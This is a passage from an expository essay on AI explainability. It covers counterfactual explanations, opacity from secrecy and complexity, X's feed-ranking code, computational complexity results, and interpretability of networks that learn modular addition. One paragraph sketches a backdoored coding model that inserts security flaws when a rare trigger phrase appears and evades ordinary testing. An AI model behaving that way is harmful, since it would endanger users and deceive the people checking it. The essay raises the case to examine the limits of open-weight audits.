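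Creel argues that the three kinds of transparency are independent. For example, an applicant who has read the loan rule knows the algorithm but may know nothing about the lender's code or computers. Knowing the rule is enough to explain most refusals, but it wouldn't reveal a programming error that counted every late payment twice.

### Explaining without opening the box

If knowing the rule is enough, people may not need to look inside the system. The sociologist Elena Esposito defends a version of this view in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), arguing that a system can be explainable without being transparent. She uses "transparency" for systems whose workings people can follow as they stand.

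When someone asks a colleague why she left a meeting early, she gives a reason, such as a train to catch. She doesn't describe the activity of her neurons, and couldn't. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Esposito holds that thoughts don't pass from one person's head into another's. Each person builds their own understanding from what the other says, and an explanation is a reformulation that helps them do so. It succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further. On this view, demanding that a machine reveal its inner processes holds it to a standard that people don't meet.

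On this view, a developer can preserve a powerful network's accuracy by adding a program that produces post-hoc explanations instead of simplifying the network. The program can also give different users different answers, which suits the variety of questions that Zednik describes.

However, the explanation may be false. Esposito accepts that the information in it will in most cases differ from the information the machine used. Suppose the lender's network rejects people mainly because of where they live, while the explaining program reports "too many missed payments". The applicant understands this explanation and can respond to it, dispute the count, or pay on time for a year and apply again. The explanation has succeeded by Esposito's standard, but the network rejects the applicant again, mainly because of where they live.

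The comparison with people doesn't remove this objection, because people's explanations can also be false. A bank manager who turned down everyone from one district and falsely blamed their payment records would still have given applicants clear reasons to discuss. Investigators wouldn't need a brain scan to expose the manager, but they would look beyond those reasons and compare decisions across districts.

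Miller also notes that the person explaining may want to persuade while the listener wants to understand, and that a less likely explanation can be the more convincing one. Researchers therefore distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the process, from merely plausible ones. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, describe how a developer can exploit this difference. Explanation methods often disagree about the same model, so the developer can try several and publish the one that found no bias. This is possible whenever the methods disagree, though Rozario and Čevora are consultants reporting their own experience with clients and give no figures.

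I think the objection narrows Esposito's claim without refuting it.

An explanation can be true of a system's behaviour without describing its inner process. For example, "With one fewer missed payment, you would have been approved" leaves out what happens inside the network, but anyone who can run the network can check whether it is true.

### Counterfactual explanations: a loan in numbers

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to the other decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without explaining the model's internal workings. If *f* is the model and *x* is an application with *f*(*x*) = refuse, the method looks for an application *x′* with *f*(*x′*) = approve that is as close to *x* as possible.

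For instance, the two-input neuron from the first loan example (0.5 × monthly income in thousands of euros, minus 1 for each missed payment, with approval above zero) refuses an applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month and has missed two payments, because the total is −0.5. Either of two changes would reverse the decision. One fewer missed payment would raise the total to 0.5. A monthly income just over 4,000 euros would also raise it above zero, since 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0.

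Which change is smaller depends on how one compares euros with payments. A common solution is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If the number of missed payments typically varies by 1 and incomes by 500 euros, the extra income counts as slightly more than 2 and the missed payment as 1, so the lender reports the missed payment. If incomes typically vary by 2,000 euros, the extra income counts as slightly more than 0.5, so the lender reports the income instead. Both statements are true, and the neuron is the same in both cases.

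This kind of explanation is contrastive, because it answers "why a refusal rather than an approval?", and it mentions only one or two factors. The lender can produce it by testing altered applications, even for a network with billions of weights, without publishing anything. An auditor can confirm it by entering the altered application.

Unfortunately, a true counterfactual can still mislead. Add a third input to the neuron, which subtracts 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district. Someone from that district who earns 3,000 euros and has missed one payment gets 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5:

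| Change to the application | Total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.5 | Refuse |
| No missed payments | 0.5 | Approve |
| Different district | 0.5 | Approve |

The lender can tell this applicant, "If you had missed no payments, we would have approved you." That is true and even good advice, but it leaves out the fact that someone living elsewhere with the same income and the same missed payment would have got the loan. Since people expect an explanation to omit most causes, the applicant has no reason to suspect that anything important is missing.

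So the objection to Esposito still applies in a different form, because it matters who selects an explanation even if every explanation is true. An applicant who can test their own what-if scenarios on the network is much better off than one who receives a single explanation chosen by the lender. A regulator who can test thousands of scenarios is better off still.

A counterfactual gives the applicant only a small part of what understanding involves, because it covers one hypothetical change to one person's application. The applicant can't safely use it to predict the decision on a friend's application, since a large network may treat a missed payment differently at another income or age. It also doesn't show whether missed payments should have affected the decision at all.

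### Disclosed or not, explainable or not

A system can thus be explainable without being disclosed, at least for some questions, and it can also be disclosed without being explainable. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in naming two main sources of opacity, secrecy and complexity, which were also on Burrell's list. A system can be secret, complex, both or neither.

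The table below gives a real system for each. The question in each case is why the system gave one particular output rather than another. The example in the first cell is a formula for apartment prices from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018).

| | Explainable | Not explainable, or only in small part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Disclosed** | The apartment price formula | Apertus 1.5 |
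| **Not disclosed** | The FICO credit score | GPT-6 Astra |

The apartment formula has three numbers, so anyone can work out a price by hand. FICO keeps its exact formulas secret, but it can work out which factors lowered a borrower's score because logistic regression adds up weighted factors. The developers of Apertus 1.5 published almost everything about it, yet they cannot fully explain why the model produces one word rather than another. OpenAI cannot fully explain this for its closed model, GPT-6 Astra, either.

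If OpenAI published everything about GPT-6 Astra, the model would be more open but no easier to explain, so it would move up a row and stay in the same column. If FICO published everything, outsiders could check the company's explanations, but most borrowers would learn little beyond the list of factors they already get. A system's column is less fixed than its row, because how well it can be explained depends on the question and the audience. For example, researchers can explain some things about Apertus, such as which of its training data contain a phrase it repeats, and a borrower who has never heard of a debt ratio may learn nothing from FICO's factors.

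### Does seeing inside a simple model help?

The apartment formula seems to be the easy case, because it is both public and simple. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who could see it actually did better than people who couldn't. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, all laypeople on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York, and the formula was

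price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some got this two-feature model, and others got one that used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group saw the numbers in the model's formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so any differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

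After practicing on ten apartments, participants assessed twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. These answers were used to measure separately how well people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it, and whether they caught its mistakes.

Seeing the model's formula helped people predict its prices only when the formula was short. People who saw the two-feature formula made the most accurate predictions, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula at all. One of its eight numbers may have confused them because it lowered the price for each additional room, to correct for the overlap with the number of bedrooms.

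In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model (0.25 points on a five-point scale) than those with the hidden eight-feature version, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

Surprisingly, seeing the formula did not help people correct the model's mistakes. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so the researchers ended the test with two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the short formula priced at $1.19 million and which had sold for $649,000. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, priced at about $1.5 million. On the invented apartment, people who could see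 the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. On the real one, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's prediction, but those who saw it gave worse estimates of the selling price. People with no model gave the best estimates for that apartment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the other three experiments to look for the reason. They first repeated the test with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused the original participants, and got much the same results. They then had 1,000 people estimate every price before showing them the model. This time, those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment.

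The last experiment, with 800 people, tested that idea. Half of the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula once again did worse than those who didn't, but there was no significant difference among participants who were warned. The most likely explanation is information overload, with people so busy with the numbers in the formula that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

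The participants were laypeople with a few minutes' practice on one very simple kind of model, so the results may not carry over to professionals or to other tasks. But they show that predicting a model and correcting it are different abilities, and that the same information can improve one and harm the other. The formula was more useful to the researchers, who could see that it overvalued bathrooms and used that to choose the apartments on which it would fail.

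## The argument that full access does not bring understanding

A large insurance company once commissioned a machine learning system from IBM, whose researchers then could not explain it to the client. One of them, Malioutov, put this down to the client's lack of training in the subject. Nautilus, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, doubts that training would have helped, because the system was a neural network. Four premises support that doubt:

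1. The code describes how to train and run a model, but the rule the model learned is in its weights.
2. The weights fix every step of the arithmetic, but people ask "why?" about other things, such as missed payments and districts.
3. Translating the arithmetic into those terms may be very hard, or the translation may be very long.
4. People have limited time and attention.

Therefore, access to everything a developer can release does not guarantee understanding.

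This conclusion is fairly modest. It requires only one system that people can examine in full and still not understand, and it is compatible with their understanding many others. The weakest point is the "may" in premise 3. If someone found a method that turned any file of weights into a short and accurate account, the argument would fail.

### What X's code revealed in 2023 and 2026

X (formerly Twitter) has published code for its "For You" feed several times, both before and after it moved most of the feed's processing into a large neural network. The feed is therefore a good test of how much of a system's rule is in its code.

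The ranking system first uses a trained model to estimate how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The code then multiplies each probability by a factor that staff chose and adds up the results. Posts with higher totals tend to appear higher in the feed.

The first release, in March 2023, included those factors. *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* (Partridge, 2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. A report had a factor of roughly −369, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

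Suppose a holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while a provocative question has a 2% chance of each. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 13.5 × 0.001 = 0.1135, and the question scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.28. The question scores more than twice as high even though it is only a tenth as likely to be liked. Anyone who had read the factors could have predicted that the feed would favour posts that start arguments, so in this case access did bring some understanding.

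But the probabilities came from models that had learned from how users engaged with earlier tweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that the code therefore doesn't directly specify how to rank tweets. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, lists model weights, key parameters and data as missing from the release. (It also reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but by the factors above it was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets.) A reader could see how much a likely reply counted, but not why the model predicted replies to one tweet and not another.

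In January 2026, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, published the code of a new system for ranking posts. According to the project's public repository, *x-algorithm*, the system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A model called Phoenix then ranks them all together. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and xAI adapted it from its open language model Grok-1.

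The older system had hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are inputs designed by engineers, such as a score for how closely two users are connected. xAI states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Phoenix instead receives a user's history of actions, such as likes and replies, and training determines what in that history matters. A reader of the 2023 code could at least see many of the things that engineers had thought relevant, much of which is no longer written in the 2026 code.

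X kept the second step, though, so the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted actions. X held back the factors at first but included them in an August release that Slashdot, quoting TechCrunch, describes as 10 to 15 times the size of the previous code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that release, counts about sixty predictions, each with its own published factor.

| Release | What a reader could learn | What was still missing |
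| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | The factors for each action, and many of the hand-made features | The ranking model's weights and its training data |
| January 2026 | The order of the steps and the architecture of the new model | The factors, the weights and the data |
| May 2026 | How the whole system runs, using a small trained model supplied with the code | The factors, and the weights of the live model |
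| August 2026 | The factors again, and many of the filters | The weights of the live model, and some rules |

So the two systems differ only in degree. In both, staff set the priorities by hand and a model learned the predictions, but the newer system relies more on the model. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI goes further, arguing that Elon Musk no longer has to tell programmers to write a political slant into the code, since it is enough for the model to have learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Nobody can confirm or refute this by reading the code, because anything the model has learned about anger would be in its weights.

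Outsiders have learned more from experiments that did not require the source code. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 users of X and found that turning on the "For You" feed may shift people's political opinions in a conservative direction, as Nature Asia (2026) reports. The shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. The researchers also found that the algorithm showed more conservative posts and ranked traditional news outlets lower.

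X's case supports the first premise but doesn't test the whole argument, because some of the system's opacity comes from secrecy. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University described the January code as "redacted" and thought that nobody could really audit the system with it. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* records that X still left out some parts in August "to reduce gameability". It is harder to say what a reader would gain if X published everything, including Phoenix's live weights.

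### Arithmetic that anyone could print out

Someone with the weights could follow every calculation behind a ranking. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, stresses that nothing in a network's computation is hidden in principle. All of it "could, in theory, be printed out", unlike the thoughts of a doctor making a diagnosis. This leaves the question of why such a printout is so hard to use.

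Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. It is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot generally say why an input leads to an output, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data led to its weights. Philosophers and computer scientists have attributed opacity to five properties of networks. To test each one, Søgaard takes a model that people can easily follow, such as a small decision tree, adds the property, and considers whether the model becomes opaque.

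Most of the features suspected of making neural networks hard to understand do not do so on their own. Networks compute with continuous quantities, but so does a decision tree that sorts people by height and age. They are nonlinear, but so is a simple tax system in which nothing is due below a threshold. Their inner neurons stand for combinations of inputs, but physicists also use mass as shorthand for volume times density.

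Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, and that neural networks have no kind of opacity that other large models lack. If a short film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, "these four outweigh those two" is a crude but usable explanation of why a model called it positive. For a review with thousands of relevant words, the same kind of explanation is useless. A very large decision tree has the same problem, as Lipton also observed.

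Training-opacity also arises because the result depends on the order in which the network receives its examples. Here, access helps a good deal. If developers discard the order, nobody can reconstruct how the weights came about. Publishing it, as the SwaFlow team did, leaves only the problem of quantity, which is still severe. Søgaard estimates that summarising the history of a network with *n* weights and *m* batches of examples means dealing with at least *m* × *n*² interactions. For Karpathy's microgpt, with 4,192 weights and 1,000 steps, that is already about 17.6 billion.

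Søgaard also proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque. Whether this is true depends on what counts as small, since even microgpt is hard to explain from its weights. The network in the next section only adds numbers, but researchers still had to work out how it did so.

Researchers can make a network smaller, sometimes removing 19 out of every 20 weights with only a small loss of performance, but a network that started with a million weights would still have 50,000. Søgaard compares shorter accounts of a network to summaries of *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full-page one. A later section discusses how much an account can leave out and still be accurate.

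### The cost of finding a reason

Computer scientists can measure part of this difficulty. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation it takes to answer the same questions about different types of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

Answering one of their questions means finding a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Take a model *M* and an input *x*, which is a row of zeros and ones. Let *y* be a copy of *x* with some entries left blank. Then *y* is a sufficient reason for the model's decision on *x* if *M* gives the same output, *M*(*x*), however one fills in the blanks. If the lender's network refuses an applicant who has missed two payments, and would have refused every possible application with two missed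 payments, then the two missed payments are a sufficient reason for the refusal.

The smallest useful example is a majority vote of three people. The model outputs 1 if at least two vote yes (1), and 0 otherwise. If the votes are 1, 1, 0, the output is 1.

| Votes held fixed | Ways to fill in the rest | Outputs | Sufficient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First = 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | No |
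| First = 1, third = 0 | 100, 110 | 0, 1 | No |
| First = 1, second = 1 | 110, 111 | 1, 1 | Yes |

No single vote is enough, so the shortest sufficient reason is that the first two people voted yes. A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, would mention only one vote, saying that the output would have been 0 if the first person had voted no. If all three people vote yes, there are three shortest sufficient reasons, one for each pair of votes.

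A computer can quickly find the shortest reason for a linear model's decision, even with thousands of inputs. The majority vote, for example, is a linear model that outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2 is zero or more. The computer ranks the inputs by how strongly they support the decision, here the two yes votes and then the no vote. It fixes them one at a time, each time checking whether the decision would hold even if all the remaining inputs went against it. With one yes vote fixed, the lowest possible total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the output could still be 0. With two fixed, it is 2 − 2 = 0, so the output must be 1, and the two yes votes are the shortest reason.

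Decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, are harder. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed reason is sufficient by following every branch that the reason leaves possible and looking for a different answer. But finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete, even for ordinary trees. This means, roughly, that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

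With a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is hard. If a network has 60 yes-or-no inputs and the reason fixes 20 of them, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to fill in the other 40, and any of them might change the output. There are also about 4,200 trillion ways to choose which 20 inputs to fix. Some methods can often avoid trying everything, but no known method avoids an enormous search in every case. Barceló and colleagues classify the problem of finding the shortest reason as Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

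The results for all the main questions are below. "Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and #P-complete problems are a class of very hard counting problems.

| Question about a model | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change that reverses this decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete (about as hard as NP-complete) |
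| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these fixed values get a yes? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

Networks are never easier than linear models or decision diagrams, which agrees with the common belief that networks are less interpretable. Neither of the other two is easier overall. Depth seems to matter too. For the smallest-change question, Barceló and colleagues showed that networks with 36 layers are harder than networks with 6, provided the weights don't have too many digits. Like most results of this kind, these depend on assumptions that nearly all computer scientists accept but nobody has proved, such as P ≠ NP.

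The first row is consistent with counterfactual explanations being easy to produce. Finding some change that reverses a decision may take only a few tries, but proving that no smaller change would reverse it is hard.

These results give premise 3 some support, but less than the table may suggest, because they describe the worst case. To prove that a question about networks is hard, Barceló and colleagues show that a network can encode another problem already known to be hard. A network trained on loan records probably doesn't encode such a problem, and the reasons for its decisions may be much easier to find. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for properties that predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice. An applicant might also be content with a reason that is slightly longer than the shortest one, or that holds for 99% of realistic applications.

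A computer can also quickly find a reason that is useless to a person. In a majority vote of 1,001 people, the shortest sufficient reason for a yes is a list of 501 people who voted yes. Nobody needs that list, because "more than half voted yes" explains the result completely.

That example also counts against Søgaard's claim that size is enough for opacity. A linear model with a million weights is large, but if every weight is 1, a person can grasp it in a moment. Opacity depends on the length of the shortest account of the model that is accurate enough for the question, and the number of weights sets only an upper limit on that length. The shortest account may be a page long for some large networks and fill a library for others, and nobody knows how long it is for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

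### Large programs that people wrote by hand

Limited attention restricts how well people can understand any kind of system, as the eight-feature apartment formula showed. Experts with good tools can handle far more than eight numbers, but they also have a limit.

One objection is that the argument would apply equally to large handwritten programs, which are also hard to follow. X's August release has 370,523 lines, which would take more than 15 working weeks to read at ten lines a minute. Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that the most widely circulated summary was by Grok Bot and carried the label "Made with AI". Many people who wanted to know what the code did were therefore relying on one AI system's account of another.

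The objection is right, but it extends the conclusion to more systems without weakening it, because access to a very large program does not guarantee that any particular reader will understand it either.

Handwritten code is easier to understand than weights of the same length, because programmers usually divide it into parts and name them. Someone who wants to know how X stops one author from filling the feed can search the code for "author diversity" and find the rule. Ten people can each study a different part, and the original programmers may be able to answer questions. Weights have no such names, and no programmer wrote them. Code can lose this advantage if the names are misleading or everyone who knew the program has left.

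### Whether the mechanism is already known

Some cognitive scientists reject the argument's starting point. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. They argue that people designed and built these systems, and therefore know a network's structure, its purpose, and the function they want it to approximate.

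Guest and colleagues think the problem is the word "understanding". They say it has no technical meaning in these debates and that people use it to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. They add that every computational system, "from pendulums to databases", will behave in ways people can't predict or control, but that experts still grasp such systems.

Much of this is true, and some of it is useful. The four premises don't imply that a network has a mind or works by unknown principles, so they don't support moving from "we can't explain this answer" to "perhaps it is conscious". Companies do have a commercial reason to make their products sound uncanny. The pendulum is also a fair example. A physicist can understand a double pendulum, one hanging from the end of another, without being able to predict where it will be in a minute, so people shouldn't have to predict a system's every output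 before they can claim to understand it.

But an applicant can know a network's structure, purpose and target without knowing what it based its refusal on. Suppose the lender trains two networks with the same architecture and purpose, and the same goal of predicting repayment. One ends up relying on missed payments and the other on the applicant's district. Everything on Guest and colleagues' list is the same for both, so the applicant cannot use it to work out whether the fair network or the unfair one refused the loan.

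The missing knowledge is of the procedure a network has learned, which lies between its purpose and its arithmetic. Knowing how one neuron works does not reveal this procedure, since both of the lender's networks consist of the same kind of neuron. This is an ordinary gap in knowledge that researchers can try to close. Guest and colleagues are right that experts already understand neural networks if "understanding" only means knowing their construction and purpose. But experts have only part of that understanding for large networks if it means being able to answer what-if questions and notice when a system has learned the wrong thing.

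### The claim that the problem was solved

The opposite mistake is to say that the gap has already closed. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee, in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Interpretability researchers publicly disputed the claim.

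The same submission makes a better case for openness when it describes open source as an "unbounded laboratory" for academics. Most research on decoding networks depends on this kind of access, which lets researchers investigate how the networks work but does not mean they already understand them.

The more dangerous half of the claim concerns integrity. Suppose someone trains a coding model to insert a security flaw whenever a request contains a certain rare phrase, and then publishes the weights. Anyone can download the file, check that it is the one the developer released, and run thousands of ordinary tests, all of which the model passes. The hidden behavior is encoded somewhere in the published weights, but to find it, an investigator would have to guess something close to the phrase or work out what the weights do.

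## A worked example: a small network that adds numbers

Clock arithmetic, or modular addition, is addition that starts again at zero when it reaches a fixed number. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 would be 37. A programmer can write the rule in one line of code.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add on a 113-hour clock, giving it examples instead of the rule. They had complete access to it. They wrote the code, could look up any of the roughly 227,000 weights, and could test it on all 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions, knowing the right answer to each. But they didn't know how the network arrived at its answers.

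The network is a transformer with one layer. It receives the two numbers as bare symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes just before 6. It looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each symbol. An attention layer mixes the two lists, 512 neurons process the mixture, and the last weights turn the neurons' activations into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network's output is the answer with the highest score.

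Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the questions. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The network could not have answered new questions just by memorising its examples, so it had to be using some general method.

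### The method in the weights

The first clue was that the numbers in the embedding repeat. If you follow one of the 128 numbers from symbol 0 to symbol 112, it rises and falls like a wave. The Fourier transform can break any such list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, where a wave of frequency *k* completes *k* cycles on the way round the clock. With 113 symbols there are 56 possible frequencies, but the embedding made much use of only six, and the later parts of the network relied on five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

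Waves are useful here because they describe positions on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at an angle of 2π*ka*/*P*, where *P* is the number of hours on the clock, and the cosine and sine of that angle are its coordinates. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. A full turn ends where it began, so the sum starts again at zero without any extra step. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network works as follows:

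1. It turns *a* and *b* into cosines and sines at a few frequencies.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine for *a* + *b*, using the school identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*), which is 1 if *c* is right and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up these values over its frequencies to get the score for *c*.

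A clock with seven hours is small enough to do by hand. Let *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2, and use frequencies 1 and 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 is five sevenths of the way round, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 has coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

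These are the coordinates of 2, and no step involved computing 9 or subtracting 7. The scores are:

| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would score 1.00 and its neighbours 0.62. Adding the second frequency widens the gap to 2.00 against 0.40. On the larger clock, a single frequency barely separates some answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel, while the right answer scores 1 at both frequencies.

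### How the researchers checked it

A search for waves in a large table of numbers may well find some, so Nanda and colleagues tested the account at several points in the network. Sines and cosines at the five frequencies reproduce the 113-by-512 table of weights that turn activations into scores, with an error of less than 0.55%. When the neurons' activations are combined as those weights combine them, the results should follow the cosine and sine for *a* + *b*, and the formula accounts for 93% to 98% of their variation. The formula in step 3 accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each possible answer to each question.

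A good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these waves, so the team also altered the network and measured the loss. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would result in a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with a formula, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
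| Remove the five frequencies' sines and cosines from what the last weights receive | 5.27 |

The network does worse than guessing without its five frequencies, but slightly better than before when only those frequencies are kept, presumably because the rest is mostly left over from memorising. The replacement test did not replace the 79 neurons that the formula fitted less well, so it leaves part of the layer unexplained.

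Four more networks, trained in the same way from different random weights, also used waves, but at other frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53. The general method was the same, but anyone who wanted the details of a new network had to analyse that network separately.

The explanation also accounted for grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they measured how much the network relied on them at earlier stages of training. The wave method started to form after about 1,400 passes and was largely in place by 9,400, while the loss on both old and new questions hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

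Working out the network's method required access to its weights. Someone who could only ask the network questions could collect all 12,769 answers, but would end up with just an addition table. Access alone was not enough, however. The weights were available from the first day, and reading the method out of them still took what Nanda and colleagues call "significant amounts of manual effort".

### Clock or Pizza?

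In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock of 59 hours and called the method described above "the Clock". Its second step multiplies cosines and sines together, which an attention layer can do, so they also trained a version whose attention layer was fixed to give both inputs equal weight. This version also learned to add perfectly, but seemed to use a different method, which they called "the Pizza".

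The Pizza averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies in the direction halfway between them, which gives half the angle of *a* + *b*, and the neurons then double that angle. When the two points are far apart, their midpoint is close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The Pizza's score at each frequency is therefore the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*P*)|, a factor that shrinks as the points move apart.

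On the seven-hour clock, four questions with the answer 2 show the difference:

| Question | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| 3 + 6 | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| 0 + 2 | 2.00 | 0.85 |

Both methods get all four questions right, so the answers alone can't show which one a network uses, but the scores can. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might have considered 75% a decent result.

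When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention layer from fixed to free, the networks moved from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Many networks fitted neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles, and the others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the inputs to the neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result. More than two years after the weights of both networks became public, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

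If they are right, step 2 of the original explanation is wrong about how the network computes the angle of *a* + *b*, but the formula for the final scores would still hold approximately. However, they used a 59-hour clock and did not re-examine the original network.

An overlapping team, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of a single one. They compare this single method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

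Because 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still produces an approximate shortlist of answers. At frequency 14, the right answer scores almost the same as those 8 or 16 away. At frequency 35, a different set of answers scores close to the right one, and with a few more frequencies only the right answer scores highly on all of them. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks without attention, and showed that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. Their account covers more networks than either earlier one because it leaves out how each network does the arithmetic.

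### The gaps that remained

Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues disagreed in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), because earlier work had described what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had run every possible input through the neurons to confirm that they doubled the angle, but this does not explain why they do.

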